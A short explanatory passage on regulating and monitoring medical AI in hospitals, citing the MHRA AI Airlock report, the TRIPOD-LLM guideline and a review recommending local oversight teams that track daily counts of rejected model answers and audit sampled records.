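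The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* collects accounts by organisations that tested medical AI in a programme run by the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator. The MHRA advised on the testing approaches, but the report states that the accounts are not the MHRA's formal policy. According to Bi and colleagues, TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for studies of language models, stresses that researchers should report computing requirements alongside performance. Published studies would be more useful to hospitals if they also reported the prompt, the parser's rules, the token limit and the number of invalid answers.

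According to a review that TU Dresden summarises, only a small share of AI systems have formal approval as medical devices, and current rules were not designed for technologies that adapt. The researchers recommend that hospitals set up local teams to oversee AI in clinical use. The team could start with the daily count of rejected answers, which is easy to collect. At a steady rate of 1%, 2,000 requests would produce about 20 rejections a day, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 33. A jump to 60 after a software update would suggest that something, such as the template, had changed. The count wouldn't reveal misread or wrong codes, so the team would also need to compare a random sample of records with the original notes.
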